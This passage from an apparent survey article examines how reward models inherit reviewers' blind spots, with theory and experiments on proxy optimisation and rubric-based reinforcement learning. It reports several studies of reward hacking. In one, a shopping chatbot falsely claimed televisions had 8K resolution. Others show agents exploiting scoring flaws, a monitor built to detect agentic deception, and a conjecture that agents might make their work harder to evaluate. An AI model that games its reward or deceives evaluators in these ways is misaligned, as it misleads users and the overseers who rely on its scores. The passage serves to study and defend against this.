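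In general, suppose a change v in the weights leaves every judgement unchanged, so that v·ε(x) = 0 for every reply x the reviewers judge. The same change alters the intended values by v·λ(x), and the ambiguity is the set of all such alterations. A belief model is complete if they are all zero, meaning that any change in the weights that affects intended value also affects some judgement. Equivalently, it is complete exactly when each reply's real feature list is a sum of multiples of the believed lists. Without C, every believed list has a zero for false doses, so no such sum can produce the real list for A.

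Completeness requires reviewers to notice each kind of error somewhere and judge how bad it is, which is much less demanding than noticing every error. Lang and Forré give a similar example in which reviewers miss a vulnerability in computer code. However, the developer needs some other way to find out that A's dose is false. The method also relies on an error having the same weight whether or not it is easy to spot. This is doubtful for drug doses, since a patient may reject an absurd dose but take a plausible one.

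Lang and Forré also relax the requirement that the developer know exactly which features the reviewers use. The developer can use a larger set of features, provided that some choice of weights reproduces the reviewers' judgements and another reproduces the intended values. If the larger model is complete, the developer can still recover the correct values. Completeness is harder to achieve with a larger set, though, because the replies must be enough to determine a weight for each extra feature. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models as the features, so that developers would not have to list them by hand, but they leave the experiments to future work.

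### Different features for different pairs

Reviewers may also respond to every feature in some comparisons and still use only a few in any one of them. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, assume that people compare two items on the features that stand out for that pair. If τ(i,j) is the set of features that stand out between items i and j, x is an item's mark on a feature and w is the feature's weight, then

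log odds of choosing i over j = sum of w × (xᵢ − xⱼ) over the features in τ(i,j)

The true ranking uses all the features. Bower and Balzano propose a "top-t" rule, in which a person comparing two items looks only at the t features that differ most between them. If t equals the total number of features, the model becomes an ordinary Bradley–Terry model in which each item's score is a weighted sum of its features.

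Such reviewers can produce a loop of preferences from a single, consistent ranking. Suppose each mark in the table is worth 0.2 points and reviewers look only at the feature with the largest gap.

| Reply | Completeness | Clarity | Brevity | Total marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A and B differ most in completeness, and 73% of reviewers choose A. B and C differ most in clarity, and 73% choose B. But A and C differ most in brevity, so 69% choose C, the worst of the three. A developer who knows the rule reviewers follow can correct for this. The log odds of A over B are 1 and the gap in completeness is five marks, so each mark is worth 0.2. The other two comparisons give the weights of clarity and brevity, and the weighted totals then rank the replies correctly. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit happens to put these three replies in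 the right order, but it places A only 0.11 points above C when the true gap is 0.4.

To learn all the weights, the developer needs comparisons that together involve every feature. If reviewers use one feature per pair, each feature must decide at least one pair, and measuring the weight of a feature that rarely decides a pair takes many comparisons. Dose accuracy could easily be such a feature. The top-t rule also assumes that reviewers notice large differences, but a reply that gives ten times the dose of another might differ from it by only one printed zero.

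Bower and Balzano take the rule τ as known and leave learning it to future work. In a simulation with 100 items and ten features, where each choice depended on one feature, a model with the correct rule became more accurate as comparisons accumulated, while a model that assumed people used all ten features did not.

Bower and Balzano's best evidence from real people comes from comparisons of US legislative districts, which should by law be compact. When people compared three districts, all of them judged the first more compact than the second and 67% judged the second more compact than the third, yet only 70% judged the first more compact than the third. If each district had a single score, the first would beat the third at least as often as it beat the second. Bower and Balzano trained their model on 5,150 comparisons and tested it against people's full rankings of larger groups of districts.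 It came closer to these rankings than the all-features model on six of seven test sets, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.06 in one and 0.14 against 0.09 in another. They used some of the full rankings to help choose t, and developers seldom have such rankings for AI replies.

The district data contained no loops among the 48 sets of three that could have shown one, so the loops in the theory may be rare in practice. On a dataset about shoes, the model did no better than one that used all the features. The results suggest that people's attention varied between pairs of districts, but are weak evidence for the top-t rule.

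In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) learn more of people's decision process from their choices. Their model transforms each feature with a learned rule, then combines the results with a fixed rule such as Bradley–Terry. A learned rule might treat all waiting times above five years as equal. The model predicted people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney at least as accurately as earlier models did. But an accurate model of people's decisions still leaves out whatever they overlooked.

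### Asking reviewers which features mattered

A developer who doesn't know which features drove a reviewer's choice can ask the reviewer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), people chose the better of two options, said which option was better on each feature, and described in words what had mattered to their choice. The reward model learned from the overall choices and the feature choices with equal weight.

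The descriptions also let the researchers create new training examples. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour, the method treats unmentioned features, such as weight and smell, as irrelevant. It swaps one or more of those features between the two mushrooms and keeps the original verdict. If only one of six features matters, a single answer can yield up to 31 additional pairs. If three matter, it yields up to seven, and if all six matter, none.

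In simulations, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning did, and its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task where real people wrote the descriptions and Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn each one into a list of relevant features.

They then ran a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and again the full method learned fastest. People who gave all three kinds of answer didn't report significantly more frustration than people who only made comparisons. But those who answered the feature questions without writing a description did, even though they had less to do than the people who gave all three. With only 12 people in each group, these differences may be due to chance, and the study is too small to show that the extra questions add little burden.

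The researchers also gave participants the scoring rule and trained them to use it, so the study shows that people can report which features matter when they already know. Reviewers of the painkiller reply have no such rule, and a reviewer who didn't notice the false dose can't mention it.

The swapping step has a mixed effect when a reviewer misses a feature. Suppose a reviewer prefers the reply with the false dose, saying it was more complete. From this pair alone, a reward model might learn that false doses are good. The swapped pair keeps the verdict but moves the false dose to the losing reply, so the two examples together teach the model that doses make no difference. This is better than rewarding errors, but the swapped copies could outweigh the judgements of the few reviewers who did look up the dose. Peng and colleagues limit the damage by swapping only between the two options the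 reviewer saw, without assuming that a feature is irrelevant everywhere. They also acknowledge that swapping one feature of a text, such as its toxicity, may be difficult.

*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a more directed question, asking people in which of two situations a named feature is better respected. The model learns from their answers how the feature's importance depends on context. A reviewer who had to say which reply handles maximum doses more safely would at least look at the doses. But someone must first think to ask about doses, and the reviewer must still be able to tell which dose is right.

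### Tests on language models

Few of these corrections have been used to train language models. Lang and colleagues tested theirs on toy installation tasks, and the reward models of Peng and colleagues were simple weighted sums of features. The closest test is by Horter and colleagues, but their method only discounts choices suspected of bias and does not work out what the reviewer would have chosen with full information.

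Two later projects that cite Lang and colleagues did train language models, but they changed the evidence that the score was based on instead of modelling the reviewer's beliefs. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the reviewer and judged a shopping chatbot after seeing the simulated result of the purchase. When feedback came straight after the conversation instead, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero, so on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With simulated outcomes, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

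The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the products, so the chatbot can't raise its score by making the outcome sound better than it is. The developer doesn't have to model the customer's beliefs, but does need a simulator that correctly predicts what would happen. A simulator that left out the drug interaction would show the painkiller reviewer a healthy patient.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models require someone to specify by hand what a reviewer might believe, an approach that doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a second AI, the monitor, to find deception in the complete record of an agent's actions. A separate verifier scores the monitor's report, giving c points for a correct accusation, zero for a correct report of no deception, and −c for anything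 else. The agent receives a penalty in proportion to the monitor's score.

They prove that honest behaviour and correct monitoring are the only stable outcome if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving and the verifier's average score is always off by less than c/2, where c is the smallest gap between the scores that correct and incorrect reports should receive. Two errors smaller than c/2 can't reverse the order of the reports. In tests with small Gemma and Qwen models, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26% more than the strongest alternative, and the gains persisted when the monitor was weaker than the agent. A monitor of this kind could discover that the chatbot never opened the drug database it claims to have consulted. But it would need to know the correct dose to catch a false dose that the chatbot gave in good faith.

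## What happens to unchecked features when a model is trained on the score?

Unless a developer corrects for what reviewers overlooked, the model trains on a score that depends on only some features of its replies. Such a score may rank existing replies fairly well and still be a poor training target. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs if maximising the score leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

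One test used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. With ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and total commuting time rose above its level under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

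### Effort moves to what the employer measures

Economists have studied this problem in workplaces. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

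In the economists' model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and effort on one task can make effort on another more costly. Suppose the employer can measure only the first task. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the worker withdraws from the second task for each unit added to the first. When an extra hour of test preparation and an extra hour of other teaching are each worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5 if the extra hour of test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, and zero if it displaces a full hour. If it makes other teaching easier, so that teachers do half an hour more of it, the best bonus is 1.5.

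The formula assumes that teachers do some unmeasured work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same assumption about a builder who will work a certain number of hours for a fixed price. The customer can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all the builder's effort to speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

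An AI developer's equivalent of paying a fixed wage is not training on the score, which also gives up any improvement from that training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer might train one model to lay out the painkiller reply and have a second model choose the doses, so that rewards for clarity don't affect that choice.

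### Attributes that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an optimiser pursues an incomplete objective, or proxy. In its model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The optimiser can take any path through the feasible states as long as it eventually raises the proxy as far as possible.

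Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level there. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a website that recommends content. Its value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100, so the best state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the website starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two at 6, for a total of 16. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement could first raise both together, then, once it reaches the limit, keep raising them by cutting diversity and well-being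 equally. The total rises to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. In the researchers' own simulations, value also rose and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

But a website that began with all four attributes at 3 would improve from 12 to 14.1, even though it lost all its diversity and well-being. The second theorem therefore adds a condition for serious harm: for any level of value, however low, the states that are both feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded region. In other words, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. This condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy can push value below any chosen level, provided that some missing attribute can fall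 far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses.

A smaller example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows that the loss depends heavily on how low the unchecked feature can fall. Value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, optimisation ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. That total of 4.25 is worse than starting with both at 3, which gives 6, but slightly better than starting with both at 2, which gives 4. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the total would be −5.7.

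Neth also objects that the second theorem excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although proxies can clearly fail under such measures. Under Neth's alternative condition, which is easier to apply, maximising the proxy ends up worse than the starting point if some missing feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. For the painkiller reply, this condition is plausible if the missing feature is safety, since no amount of completeness makes up for the most dangerous advice. It is much less plausible if the missing feature is layout. These results describe what happens when the score reaches its maximum, but developers usually stop training long before then, and the results don't establish how soon optimisation becomes harmful.

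### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the optimiser keep every attribute missing from the proxy at its current level, so that any gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a gain in value. This is difficult because the optimiser has to avoid changing many attributes that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is to change the proxy as the situation changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the website example, sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 1/4 for revenue and engagement and 1/12 for diversity and well-being, so a proxy based on revenue and engagement is a good choice. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the developer should stop or switch to another proxy.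 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value keeps rising if the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, the optimiser doesn't waste resources, and it moves slowly compared with the proxy updates. If the optimiser might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

They also combine the remedies. The process reaches the best possible state if each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds the rest fixed. Neth points out that the developer must then know every attribute's sensitivity, which requires measuring what the proxy was meant to avoid measuring. Neth more modestly suggests stopping as soon as overall value begins to fall, which only requires the developer to notice the direction of change. Pharmacists could fully review a small sample of painkiller replies at intervals during training, and the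 developer could keep the version from just before the decline.

RLHF already limits side effects in a rough way, by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the score minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be smaller when the score correlates more strongly with the true reward. In their tests, a penalty that also accounted for which situations the model reaches worked better. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, similarly find that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount can make a flawed objective produce valuable outcomes. Under their conditions, the same objective leads to catastrophe when the AI is capable enough.

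### Covering every feature with the wrong weights

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the missing features to the score may not solve the problem. They study proxies that reward every attribute people care about but may trade them off differently than people would. In one of their examples, an AI runs a restaurant under a proxy that rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

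Such a proxy always leads to a state in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Cross and colleagues prove that if people place a low value on any of these states, some such proxy leads to it. The theorem assumes that the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit. It shows that a bad proxy exists but not that training is likely to produce one.

In the website example, suppose the proxy includes all four attributes but gives revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. Optimisation ends with revenue at about 9.9, the others at about 1 each, and a total of 12.8, compared with 14.1 for the proxy that left out two attributes. Adding features to a score can therefore help less than correcting its existing weights.

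Adding scores together also causes problems when one feature is worth little without another. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes training models to write code that is both correct and fast. When the researchers added the two rewards, fast but wrong code could still earn partial credit, and the model lost a lot of correctness for limited gains in speed. Rewarding speed only when the code was correct avoided this trade-off. The same rule for the painkiller reply would give no credit for clarity unless the doses were right, but the reviewer would then have to check the doses.

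### Predicting where the effort goes

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI training. Their main result depends on four axioms: an output has several features, the evaluation covers only some of them, the model responds to the evaluation, and its effort is limited. They also assume that the model puts separate effort into each feature and that extra effort brings diminishing returns.

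Let w be a feature's true importance, r its weight in the score, and λ the degree to which the score drives the model's behaviour, from 0 to 1. The model divides its effort as if each feature had this effective weight:

checked feature: λr + (1 − λ)w

unchecked feature: (1 − λ)w

The distortion index is the effective weight divided by w. It is 1 − λ for every unchecked feature and higher for every checked one. Wang and Huang prove that unchecked features never get more effort than under the ideal division, and that the output is worth less overall.

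Suppose two features matter equally, so w = 1 for both. The quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The score rewards only the first feature, with r = 1, and has 80% of the weight in the model's objective, so λ = 0.8. The effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for the checked feature and 0.2 for the unchecked one. Effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, so it splits 1 to 0.04, and the checked feature gets 96% of it.

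The ideal division is half and half, which gives each feature a quality of 0.71 and a total value of 1.41. Training on the score raises the checked feature's quality to 0.98 and lowers the unchecked one's to 0.20. The total value falls by about 17%, to 1.18, but someone who sees only the score sees an improvement of 39%.

Wang and Huang state that a checked feature gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The worked case contradicts this, because the checked feature's index is 1 and its effort nearly doubles. Whether a feature gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other features. With square-root returns, a feature gets more than its ideal share of effort if its squared index is above the average squared index across features, weighted by their ideal effort.

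The index could still help a developer decide which features to watch. Wang and Huang suggest estimating r from the reward model and w from experts. If reviewers struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward model will give user satisfaction too much weight compared with accuracy, and the index will predict flattery.

Training experiments give mixed support to the idea that models improve most on the features given the most weight in the reward. In *RELATE* (2026), a paper on a system for writing advertisements, a model rewarded only for the structure of its text had the best structure scores but low diversity and poor meaning. But Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, found that giving a feature more weight didn't necessarily improve it. They trained two language models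 to turn descriptions of business processes into diagrams, using 48 combinations of rewards and training settings. The rewards were for correct syntax, ease of understanding and faithfulness to the description.

Giving one of these qualities extra weight did not improve it, and sometimes the model collapsed into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams. Equal weights worked best. The theory assumes that the model finds the division of effort that earns the most reward, but a real training run can get stuck. The outcome of a particular run therefore can't be reliably predicted from the weights, even if they show the direction of the incentives.

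### Agents with many tools

Wang and Huang's fifth axiom concerns AI agents that combine tools, such as a search engine, a database and an email program. Each tool adds at least one feature, because the agent may use it well or badly. Many pairs add another, because the agent may pass the wrong result from one tool to the next. With T tools, the number of features is at least

T + α × T(T − 1)/2

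where α is the share of pairs that interact. If the developer's budget for evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of features it covers falls towards zero. The table assumes that every pair interacts and that the developer can afford to cover three features per tool.

| Tools | Features | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 100% |
| 20 | 210 | 29% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 6% |

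If only one pair in ten interacts, 100 tools create 595 features and the same budget covers half of them.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must get worse as coverage falls, but their proof relies on a relationship that their main theorem doesn't establish. In the worked case, extended to many equally important features, the loss is 17% when the score covers half of them, peaks at 25% when it covers a sixth, and falls to 7% when it covers one in a hundred. In that last case, each checked feature gets 25 times as much effort as each unchecked one, but the checked features together take only about a fifth of the total, and the model divides the rest evenly among the unchecked ones.

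The pattern reverses if the total reward stays the same no matter how few features share it. The loss then rises from 22% when half the features are checked to 88% when 1% are checked. Rubric scores usually work this way, because the weights of the listed criteria always add up to 100%.

A single overall judgement of the agent's work avoids the need to list every interaction only if it responds to errors in how the agent combines its tools. A reviewer who reads only the final answer will miss many of these errors. Wang and Huang object that one number covers only one dimension of quality, but intended value is also a single number, and a model that maximised it would do exactly what people want.

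The available experiments are consistent with Wang and Huang's prediction but don't isolate the cause. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a research agent that was rewarded only for its final answer and format and tended to overuse tools when it had more of them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents generally exploited flaws in the scoring more often as tasks required longer chains of tool use. The rate rose sharply at five steps and then levelled off. Five-step tasks were also the first to include work that agents couldn't check for themselves, so length alone may not explain the increase. A better test would give the same model different numbers of tools, keep the task and scoring fixed, and measure features that the score doesn't cover.

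Wang and Huang also conjecture, but do not prove, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to spend effort on making its work harder to evaluate. The number of checked features could then fall even if the developer's budget grew.

### When unchecked features improve too

The worked case assumes that effort on one feature has no effect on the other. In practice, careful reasoning about a patient's medicines could make a reply both more complete and safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom would call such tasks complements, or substitutes if effort on one made effort on the other harder. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws the same comparison for features of AI outputs that depend on one another.

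The table changes one assumption of the worked case at a time. In each row, the loss is relative to the best division of effort under that row's assumptions.

| Assumption | Effort on the checked feature | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features, score drives the model 80% | 96% | 17% |
| Score drives the model only 50% | 80% | 5% |
| Each gain in the checked feature raises the unchecked one by half as much | 97% | 8% |
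| Each gain in the checked feature lowers the unchecked one by half as much | 95% | 37% |

Positive spillover halves the loss even though slightly more effort goes to the checked feature. Wang and Huang accept that spillovers reduce the harm, but argue that some remains unless the checked features fully determine the unchecked ones. Negative spillover matters just as much. For example, rewarding completeness can make a reply longer, however much effort the model puts into brevity.

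A model that already puts effort into unchecked features also loses less, as the second row shows. The loss may therefore depend heavily on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, for example by imitating careful medical advice. The worked case compares the trained model with an ideal one, but no developer starts with an ideal model. If the original model spent only 10% of its effort on the checked feature, its total value would be 1.26, and training would first raise that value and then lower it.

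Finally, total effort may not be fixed. A language model can write longer replies or reason longer before answering, and training can make it more skilled. In the original case, 44% more total effort would restore the total value, but restoring the unchecked feature to its former quality would take 13 times as much total effort.

### How to tell which case holds

Correlations among existing replies can't show which of these cases applies, because training may change them. A developer would have to train on different features and compare the results, for example by training one copy of a model on completeness and another on clarity, and leaving a third untrained. Pharmacists who didn't know which copy had written which reply would then examine all ten features in a random sample from each. If safety improves in the copy trained on completeness, the spillover outweighs any loss of effort. If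 safety falls, the developer should extend the checks or stop training earlier. In their rubric experiments, Mahmoud and colleagues found declines of this kind in features that the rubrics left out.

To find out why safety fell, the developer could repeat the training and allow the model more reasoning. If safety fell because the model had too little reasoning available, it should recover at least partly. If safety fell because more complete answers bury the important warning, more reasoning may not help.

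Measuring λ is harder. Wang and Huang propose comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation, but training changes the model itself. A chatbot that has learned to neglect doses may neglect them whether or not anyone is scoring it, so the comparison could miss the score's influence. Comparing copies trained for different lengths of time avoids this problem.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare error requires a large sample. Suppose 5% of replies give a dangerous dose before training and 10% do afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting this change at the usual 5% significance level, the pharmacists would need to check about 430 replies from each version. At three minutes per reply, checking both sets would take 43 hours.

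## How well do rubrics and checklists work as rewards?

With a rubric, the developer chooses which features count, and how much, before training starts. A rubric for the painkiller question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives the correct maximum daily dose | 5 |
| Warns about the painkiller that interacts with his blood-pressure drug | 5 |
| Says how long he can take the tablets | 3 |
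| Says when he should see a doctor | 2 |

The verifier gives each criterion a verdict g, which is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With weights w, the reward is

reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose the chatbot's three-page reply, with its false dose and missed interaction, meets only the last two criteria. An accurate verifier gives it 5/15, or 0.33. A careless verifier that accepts any maximum dose and any mention of the interacting painkiller gives it 1. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights. In the formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use, a reply that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight.

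Developers usually train on this reward with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, often 8 or 16, and the algorithm compares each reply with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely. If all the replies in a group meet a criterion, or all fail it, that criterion has no effect on the update.

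### What a list adds to a single score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of training for medicine and science, where few questions have an answer that a program can check. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write about seven or eight criteria. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with their best method scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on a single rating from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it scored up to 7% higher.

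A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. All the models trained on HealthBench prompts and took a test on 1,000 others.

| What the judge saw besides the reply | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

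A rubric or a reference answer alone added about eight points, and a rubric written from the reference answer added twelve. Rubrics helped smaller judge models most. Criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria used for every prompt, such as "response is concise".

The best method, however, had the judge see the whole rubric and give one overall rating instead of using the formula above, so the judge could mark a reply down for a fault that no criterion mentioned. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums gave more control but could be brittle. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for showing a judge a good list than for adding up yes-or-no verdicts.

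Rubrics can also distinguish between replies that a pass-or-fail test would score the same. If a model passes such a test 10% of the time, there is a 43% chance that all eight replies in a group get the same result. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. They combined the rubric with a graded measure of search results. This reward varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, and improved retrieval by up to 6%. These improvements can't be attributed to the rubric alone, because the measure of search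 results was also graded.

Splitting quality into separate criteria should also make each verdict easier. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each cover one aspect of quality, because wrongly giving credit often harms reinforcement learning more than wrongly withholding it. Its early experiments showed signs of reward hacking. Models trained to complete a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

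### Verifier errors grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked such errors throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each domain had one run with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong verifier. The panel of stronger models was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never affected training.

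Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 prompts per domain and looked for criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous test. They defined

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
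| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | Stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong verifier | Stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the weak medical run, about two thirds of the credits the model had newly gained were wrong, according to the panel. Part of the rise in this share may reflect genuine improvements becoming rarer. The figures are conservative, because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. With the weak medical verifier, the rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

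The medical model trained with the weak verifier also eventually got worse on HealthBench. Its score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the training reward kept climbing. With the strong verifier, the score reached 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups, so the shares are approximate. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some of them, such as giving the dose limit without the kidney warning. In 35%, the verifier credited something the reply had only implied. For example, it might accept "follow the instructions on the packet" as a statement of the maximum dose. In the other 29%, the match was too loose, as when a general paragraph on side effects earns credit for a particular drug interaction. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors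 as the strong one, but they were divided among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

Deleting text tests more directly whether a verdict depends on what the reply contains. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 replies that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead removed general remarks and kept the required content, the judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only 11 percentage points more than removing general remarks did. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but that is unlikely to explain such high rates.

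### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

A panel of three leading models is expensive to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. They show the model the rubric and have it write ten replies to each test prompt. They then calculate how probable the same model finds those replies with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

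A token is a word or part of a word. The gap is normally negative, because the model assigns these replies a higher probability when it is given the rubric. As the model learns to write such replies without the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, both peaked partway through training, but the verifiers' own scores gave no reason to stop.

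The gap works because a model's replies score much higher on the rubric when the model can see it while writing. On the medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the model could see the criteria and 0.25 when it couldn't. During training with the weak verifier, the score without the criteria never rose above 0.38. The model could therefore already do much of what the training was meant to teach.

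However, the signal measures only how closely the model's usual replies resemble replies written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric omits something important, the gap between the two can keep narrowing while quality falls. This seems to have happened in the medical run with the strong verifier, where the gap narrowed until the end even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

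To test any warning signal more strictly, researchers need to know what the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which they plant known biases in the AI judge and identify when the model begins to exploit them. They also explore an AI agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

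### The list can be wrong even when the verifier is right

Mahmoud and colleagues compared judging with and without the rubric on 500 medical prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the model trained with the strong verifier on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts that remained after excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't.

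When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several features. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts, where the researchers repeated the comparison with the same trained model.

| Feature | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
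| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

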